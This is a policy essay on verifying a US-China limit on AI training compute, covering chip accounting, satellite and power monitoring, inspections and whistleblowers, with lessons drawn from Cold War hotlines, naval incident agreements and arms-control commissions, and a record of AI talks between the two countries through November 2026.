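Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek's V3 took. It uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they achieve 35% of that speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

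10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the site draws about 140 megawatts day and night, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. That would be very hard to conceal. The country could use fewer chips, but the run would then take longer:

| Operations in the run | 100,000 chips (140 MW) | 10,000 chips (14 MW) | 1,000 chips (1.4 MW) |
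|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 10²⁶ | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 10²⁷ | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban training above a fixed limit. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at 10²⁴. The lowest limit is the hardest to check because, according to the paper's table, 1,000 chips would break it in a month, while a small hidden site could not break the highest limit in any useful time.

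Any fixed limit also gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If this continues, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which 3,700 of the same chips could do in 33 days on about 5 megawatts. If newer chips did four times as much work per watt, 1.3 megawatts would be enough. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have many more small sites to find.

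Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that no agreement can hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They want verification to cover the newest models for long enough that defenders can prepare. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities from more time to reason, without a new training run, so counting training operations will become a less and less complete measure of what a model can do.

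### Following the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheater needs only one gap, so an agreement is about as strong as the weakest of these checks.

Chip accounting is mainly a check against undeclared data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep track of new chips much as the draft treaty proposes, because there are so few suppliers and nobody could secretly build a factory that made frontier chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification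 research also recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, many of which don't train AI. But China makes some of its own AI chips, so its government would have to let foreign inspectors into those factories.

The larger problem is the chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a harder search, enough for ten of the 100,000-chip runs at once. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

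Once a country has registered its chips, spot checks work well for detecting large diversions. Suppose it registers a million chips and secretly moves 100,000 elsewhere. Each randomly chosen chip has a one-in-ten chance of being missing, so 44 checks would find at least one missing chip 99% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). If the country moved only 1,000, 44 checks would find one 4% of the time, and inspectors would need about 4,600 checks to reach 99%. But 1,000 chips would take nine years to complete the run in the example.

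Chips could also report their own location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a cheater might fake the signal and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this.

### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can look for unregistered chips without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, whereas an AI site this size might cover 2,000 square metres and have a row of them. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

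The coolers on a site with 1,000 AI chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite imagery as usable within a year but unlikely to distinguish even a large AI data centre from an ordinary one.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power all night, as data centres do, and some use up to 500 megawatts. Power companies would also have to hand over the records, so this check works only in a country that cooperates.

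These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. When somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a harder case for inspectors, in which developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of speed. Satellites would then help much less.

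### Inside the data centre

Inspectors with access to a declared site can count its chips and see how they are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Inspectors can also confirm that machines are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort because it is reliable when no other measure is. A ban on running certain chips would therefore be easier to check than a limit on what they may do, but the owner would give up far more.

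To learn what a running chip computes, inspectors need instruments. Most designs rely on a short code, a kind of digital fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the data behind it but doesn't reveal that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record such codes for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Combined with the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, a check could go like this:

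1. A recorder on the data centre's cables turns the traffic into fingerprints with the time attached. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data.
2. The operator declares what the chips were doing.
3. Some time later, the inspectors pick parts of the record at random.
4. The operator brings the data and programs for those parts to a data centre that both countries guard.
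5. Trusted computers there confirm that the fingerprints match, rerun some of the work and compare the results.
6. Only an answer such as "matches" leaves the building.

The method fails if the operator can send data around the recorder, so inspectors would have to search the site for other connections and keep watching it. A dishonest operator might also invent plausible results for work the chips never did, and Baker and colleagues say countering this needs further tests.

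Power meters on the machines offer a separate check. If a site drew more electricity than its declared work should have used, the chips may have been doing undeclared work. If the meters can be wrong by 5%, a declared site of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Those 5,000 chips would need about 22 months to perform 10²⁶ operations but only a week to perform 10²⁴, so the meters are accurate enough to check a limit of 10²⁶ but not one of 10²⁴.

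The chips could also record their own work, which would reveal more than the other methods. Some already have security features meant to block unapproved software. But in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would resist a determined government. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

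Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install external recorders after several months of focused work, but that new chip features would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, expect both to be open to cheating until researchers make much more progress. The second judgement looks safer, because inspectors would face a major power's best hackers and most of these devices don't yet exist outside research.

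### Staff and spies

People working on a secret AI project may report it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, and interviews as nearly so. If a hidden run involves 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families would lower both chances, and AI that does more of the engineering would let it manage with fewer people. Harack and colleagues consider whistleblowing and interviews too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful because governments could set them up quickly.

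National intelligence agencies already look for the same secrets without permission, by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders and breaking into networks. They might well discover that a rival has left a site out of its declaration. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spies could follow everything a rival's data centres compute. A government that finds evidence this way may also be unable to show it without revealing its source, which makes it hard to persuade a third country or the kind of commission that heard Cold War complaints.

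### What a check gives away

Any check on whether a state is keeping its promise also gives its rival other information. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures produced by any instrument.

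Chip records could show a rival how fast a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Daley expects AI to increase this risk, because better software will extract more from harmless-looking data, including data that the rival stored years earlier. A government that fears this will offer less access. The other government will then have more doubts and demand more access, and domestic opponents of the deal can cite every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

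Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Under the fingerprint scheme, for example, inspectors see only codes and a final answer. Daley replies that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. The recorders could also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use one simple design, build it together if possible, and take apart random samples.

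China may object to inspections more than the United States does. Kimmel writes that Beijing is reluctant to be as open as arms control requires, and that it is building up its nuclear forces rather than negotiating while it is behind. A country that is behind in AI has the same reason to refuse inspections that would confirm that it is behind.

### Cheating that is large enough to matter

Perfect checks may be unnecessary. If a violation has to be large to change the balance of power, the two governments need only notice large ones, early enough to respond. Suppose all the methods together have a 20% chance each month (an invented figure) of exposing a hidden site with 10,000 chips. Such a site would need 11 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the chance of discovery before the run finished would be 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%.

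Better algorithms reduce that protection quickly. A year later, reaching the same ability would take less than four months, and the chance of discovery would fall to 56%, then to 24% after two years. Partial checks therefore suit an agreement meant to last a year or two, such as the slowdown Amodei wants, much better than a permanent ban.

They also suit some beliefs about AI better than others. If a small lead can't become a lasting monopoly, a government that discovers a violation late loses little because it can catch up. If the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, a 9% chance of missing a violation may be too high, and a warning is useless once the rival has trained and copied the model. Bessent would presumably want far better odds than a leader who fears losing control of AI about as much as losing the race.

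Even then, a country could cheat on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips working for months. A few hundred chips running a stolen or previously trained model could support a serious hacking campaign, and none of the checks is reliable at that scale.

Daley proposes an agreement that suits these limits. The United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors watch them, without capping them. Each would get a warning of the other's progress, which is less valuable than a halt but gives both less reason to cheat. The monitors would need a quick way to demand an explanation, because the evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues would first request clarification, then inspect more closely and temporarily pause the suspect machines.

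Governments could start testing the verification tools before agreeing on any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying them on exported chips, whose locations and uses the United States already has a reason to check. The American think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Outside government, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) in November, which discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

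An international group of scientists spent two decades trying out methods for detecting nuclear tests, and a treaty later adopted those methods. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint work in much shorter cycles.

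## How hotlines and dispute bodies between adversaries have worked

No check on AI is likely to be conclusive, so governments that made an agreement would often argue over ambiguous evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union had that problem with missiles and warships, and they set up hotlines, rules of conduct and joint commissions to deal with it. Some of these worked for decades, even while relations were terrible, but others broke down once one government no longer wanted a settlement.

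### The hotline in the Six-Day War

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet and American leaders waited hours for each other's messages. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had suggested a direct line in 1958, but negotiations stalled until the crisis showed the need for one, according to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017). The two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a line for emergencies. They chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because they feared outbursts and mistranslations on the telephone. Operators tested the line with passages of literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

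Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. The most useful concerned the USS Liberty, an American spy ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for an attack on Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to explain the flight. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

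Another exchange was only partly successful. Soviet newspapers were accusing American planes of joining the war, and Johnson reminded Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Soviet officials checked with their ships in the Mediterranean, found that the charge was false, and had the newspapers drop it. But Kosygin didn't tell Johnson this, so American diplomats spent days rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already abandoned.

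On 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and assured Kosygin that Israel would not take Damascus. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to the calm American reaction.

The rest of the Soviet government worked too slowly for the hotline. On 6 June, Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the Politburo had agreed on its content. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor place to negotiate and loses much of its value if ordinary diplomats are too slow to act on its messages. The line had also gone unused for more than three weeks while the crisis built up.

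In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock in Washington and Moscow. The centres send each other standard notices, for example before a ballistic missile test. The governments agreed in advance what to report, so nobody has to decide in a crisis whether to speak. This routine has lasted better than many treaties. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The centres help little with events that no agreement covers.

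### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other constantly, bumping ships and flying mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in late 1970. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the issue, Richard Moss of the Naval War College writes for the U.S. Naval Institute, but they have never resolved it.

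The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 requires ships to stay well clear of each other. Crews may not simulate attacks on other ships or shine searchlights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. A navy with a complaint takes it to the other navy's attaché, an officer at the embassy, and the two navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats another writer's figures that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. But according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler counts just over 300 reportable incidents between the American navy and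 the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year. The two counts must define an incident differently, so the fall after 1972 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The annual review helped the agreement last. Before the first meeting, in 1973, the American admiral John Weinel told his delegation not to boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). Both sides made complaints. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

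The agreement also survived bad years in US-Soviet relations. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow two weeks later (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans showed their displeasure by declining lavish entertainment. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the search for wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped.

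But the rules covered only the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that were testing Moscow's claims to territorial waters in the Black Sea. The governments needed a separate agreement on passage through such waters. The rules also have no penalties, and Russian attack aircraft have flown very close to American ships several times since 2014.

### Complaints in private

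Missile treaties needed a different procedure, because satellite pictures often had more than one explanation. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, in which Soviet and American officials discussed compliance in private in Geneva. It covered the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles too. Neither side could outvote the other, and the commission could not punish anyone. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of the complaints, among them these:

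| Complaint | Raised by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile bases, 1973 | United States | Moscow said they were launch-control posts. Washington came to agree and closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to track ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | United States | Moscow denied testing it for missile defence, but the activity stopped |
| Large covers over American missile silos, from 1973 | Soviet Union | Washington nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
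| The size of the new Soviet SS-19 missile, 1975 | United States | The 1972 agreement never defined a "heavy" missile, so negotiators wrote a definition into the next treaty |
| 41 old Soviet launchers still standing after the deadline, 1976 | Moscow admitted it before Washington asked | Moscow held back new submarines until it had finished the work |

President Carter's administration was asking the Senate to approve the next treaty, so it had a reason to make the commission look good. But the account also describes American concessions and some remaining Soviet lapses. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let officials clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders called it a violation. Officials could also raise complaints without revealing how they had learned of the activity.

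The commission failed to settle the most serious complaint. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The American commissioner asked for a halt, and his Soviet counterpart called the charge "groundless", according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report of the time. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, a Soviet official admitted that it contradicted the treaty.

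Moscow did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted further arms treaties, and American officials had warned that the Senate would probably reject one while the radar stood. They also argue that the commission helped because both sides agreed on what the dispute was about, even while Moscow denied a violation.

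Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control, said that the commission dealt with ambiguities when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Perle was right about its limits, because the commission did well when the accused government could explain itself or make an easy change, and badly when that government had to admit a violation. But the quarrel also suited the Reagan administration, which was promoting a missile defence programme that the treaty did not allow. Moscow complained in turn about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that this complaint had some technical merit, though Stefanovich (2020) thinks they give it too little attention. Moscow gained nothing from it.

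### Settlements that depended on politics

The 1991 START treaty between Washington and Moscow barred either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, though it did not look different from the Topol-M as a new type was supposed to. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers and attach a red box to each missile's container. Podvig and Woolf think both governments knew that the missile could count as a violation. The two sides avoided a quarrel, but Russia kept the extra warheads.

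The other dispute ended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but the treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016, and the Americans did not publicly name the missile until 2017. They never gave Russia the evidence that the missile had flown too far. Russia almost certainly knew which missile they meant, but the secrecy let Moscow say it had nothing to answer. Washington left the treaty in 2019.

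The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, had a similar commission. For most of a decade it handled technical complaints, such as Russian doubts about whether Americans had permanently converted some submarine tubes and bombers. In 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, called off a commission meeting that November, and suspended the treaty in February 2023, largely because of American support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026. A summit of Trump, Xi and Putin in November produced no replacement, according to the National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. The commission could have kept handling technical complaints, but it had no means of settling the dispute over Ukraine.

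The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set up a dispute process that was meant to work without the accused government's consent. A complaint went to a joint commission and then to foreign ministers or an advisory board, with deadlines that added up to 35 days. A government that was still dissatisfied could go to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after another 30 days, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback", unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not shield Iran.

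The United States left the deal in 2018, and the procedure did not penalise it for leaving. Iran then broke the limits on its nuclear programme step by step. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in 2020, let the deadlines slip, and finally triggered snapback in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. The mechanism worked as designed, but Iran did not return to the limits, and the war with Iran began five months later. The mechanism would be even less useful between the United States and China, since each can veto any Council resolution against itself.

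### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, borrowing many of its provisions from the US-Soviet one. Its first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held the crew for 11 days. The American ambassador negotiated their release with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. Officials did not discuss the collision under the maritime agreement until months later, first in Guam and then in Beijing. The two governments still disagreed about whether American forces could spy so close to the Chinese coast.

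Encounters at sea continued. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and then stopped in front of the ship. Pedrozo says that civilian agencies and civilian boats did most of the harassing in those years, so a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered it.

Beijing also cancelled the maritime consultations themselves in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing refused and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The consultations resumed in 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to reopen military contacts.

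Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, gives several reasons why the Chinese arrangement has done worse than the Soviet one. Each government now publicises the other's misbehaviour, which makes it hard for a Chinese admiral to admit a mistake, as a Soviet admiral did privately in the 1980s when he said he would punish the pilot. Only the two defence ministries signed the Chinese agreement, whereas the Soviet one bound the two governments. Winkler would like the presidents to sign a new one.

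### Who gains from restraint

The arrangements that lasted covered a few kinds of behaviour, and the professionals who ran them met regularly and in private. But the Chinese agreement had most of these features too, so they can't be enough to make an arrangement last.

The larger difference is that the Soviet Union had more to gain from restraint than China does. American and Soviet ships met in many seas, and each navy had its own crews to protect. The Soviet navy also gained prestige at home from dealing directly with the Americans. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal, but that recognition was part of why the Soviet navy wanted to keep its agreement. Most encounters with China take place near the Chinese coast, where Beijing wants American ships to leave, and safer encounters make it easier for them to stay. The American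 admiral Samuel Paparo has said he believes Chinese crews have orders to be more aggressive, and if so, the incidents are policy rather than accidents.

Governments may also sign such agreements only when they already want calm, so the agreements get credit for an earlier change in attitude. Podvig and Woolf write that most experts think better relations between Washington and Moscow produced the nuclear treaties of 1987 and 1991, rather than the other way round. The fall in naval incidents may also be partly a return to the average after a bad year. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents averaged 60 a year, and that the two governments reached an agreement after a year of 100 and saw 40 two years later. A return to the average would account for 40 of the 60 fewer incidents. The American fleet was also shrinking as the Vietnam War wound down, so there were fewer ships to collide.

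The years when relations were hostile are better evidence of whether the agreement worked. In 1983, only weeks after their country had shot down the airliner, Soviet crews stopped interfering after a protest under the agreement. The Black Sea ramming also suggests that the rules made a difference, since it happened in waters the agreement did not cover. But this is weaker support, because the two governments disagreed more about territorial waters than about the high seas. An agreement can help a government that wants calm to control its own forces, but it probably can't change the aims of a hostile one.

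### Where AI fits the record

As in the naval case, both sides are at risk from accidents. The United States and China depend on computer networks that the other's AI agents could damage by mistake, so both would gain from an agreed way to ask each other questions. That interest would be weaker if one country's networks became much safer than the other's. A government that wanted its rival to feel exposed might prefer to leave it uncertain, as Beijing seems to do near its coast.

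Private ownership makes AI harder to manage. A navy can discipline a captain, and Johnson could tell Kosygin about the carrier planes because they were under his command. With AI, a government may know only what the company has told it, and OpenAI itself did not notice the Medicare intrusion at first. AI companies are more like the Chinese cargo ships of 2009, which no agreement covered, than the warships covered by the 1972 agreement. A government that signs an AI agreement therefore has to be able to give its companies orders.

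AI agents are also harder to attribute than warships, which fly flags, or the Krasnoyarsk radar, which stayed in one place long enough for American congressmen to visit it. The dispute over the Russian cruise missile is a warning that a government accused on evidence it can't see can deny everything, whether or not it is guilty.

The old commissions were also slow. Washington took about four years to close its complaint about the Soviet silos, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six. That did little harm when building a radar took most of a decade. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI can do would double 20 times in six years, and a model that prompted a complaint would be out of use long before the dispute was settled.

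## What leaders have agreed on AI so far

American and Soviet naval officers had written rules and a yearly meeting to argue about them. On AI, the United States and China have a few sentences, mostly in separate statements that each government wrote for its own public. The leaders probably did agree on something where the two versions match, but when only one government mentions a promise, the other may not feel bound by it.

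### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table". Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

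Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments published the same sentence, in which the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also made a very vague commitment to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

The sentence on nuclear weapons is the most precise agreement the two countries have made on AI. It was easy to agree on because neither is known to want machines to launch its missiles. But it covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch based entirely on a software warning of an attack. Neither government offered the other any way to check compliance.

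Official talks then stopped. In September 2026 Xiao called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Biden was still president for the first eight months of that gap, so the change of president explains only part of it.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's own list of results included Boeing aircraft, beef, Iran and North Korea but not AI, according to Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, but The Next Web (2026) judged this more a "procedural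 signal" than a policy.

According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the trade and investment boards that the two leaders created in May were a "management device" and were likely to leave the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips, "outside the room". By the end of the summer, AI was back on the agenda. Science ministers from the two countries met at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both governments signed a set of "Carolina Principles" on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory.

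On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They talked mostly about trade, and the official Chinese account ends with one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

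Security officials and diplomats held the talks in Geneva, while trade negotiators held those in New York. The trade negotiators have direct access to both presidents and are used to making deals, which probably helped. But they also negotiate over chip controls, and looser controls were one of Xi's main requests that week. A government could withhold cooperation on AI to get a concession on trade, or the other way round.

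Trump's public position hardly moved. On 24 September, before his meeting with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. A few hours later, standing next to him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the summit they published these terms, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026):

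| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | Still "AI" |

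On the last point, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the wording the Americans use, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it shows that one government may announce an agreement when the other has only responded politely. The two governments' accounts match on everything else, unlike in May.

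As Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the terms the two countries agree on don't define an incident or a notice. They also leave out staffing and deadlines. By comparison, the 1963 memorandum that set up the Soviet-American hotline had an annex specifying the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the teleprinters each country would supply to the other. The hotline was working 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The same interval from the White House's announcement of the AI channel ends on 5 December 2026. When Bessent described the plans on 10 November, he did not indicate whether the channel was operating, VOA reported.

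The two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent got into a military network, that work could matter more than the AI channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent added to the September terms in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is a sensible subject for the first few meetings, because officials can explain how they test a model without handing it over.

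Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI followed.

In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was Xi's statement, not a joint agreement, and it does not mention armed forces.

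Trump gave his version in Washington on 20 November, saying that AI might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same report mentions that a run of US technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may help explain his change of tone.

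Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview that day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff (2026). The White House's summary of the trip, published the same day, was titled *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). Some days later, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

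Both governments recorded the narrow promise of 2024, but the evidence for the much broader promise of 2026 is what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television. That doesn't mean he invented it, since Beijing may think "under human control" covers the point, and it rarely says much about its armed forces. But nobody can hold Xi to a promise he has not been heard to make, and Chinese officers have no public text to follow.

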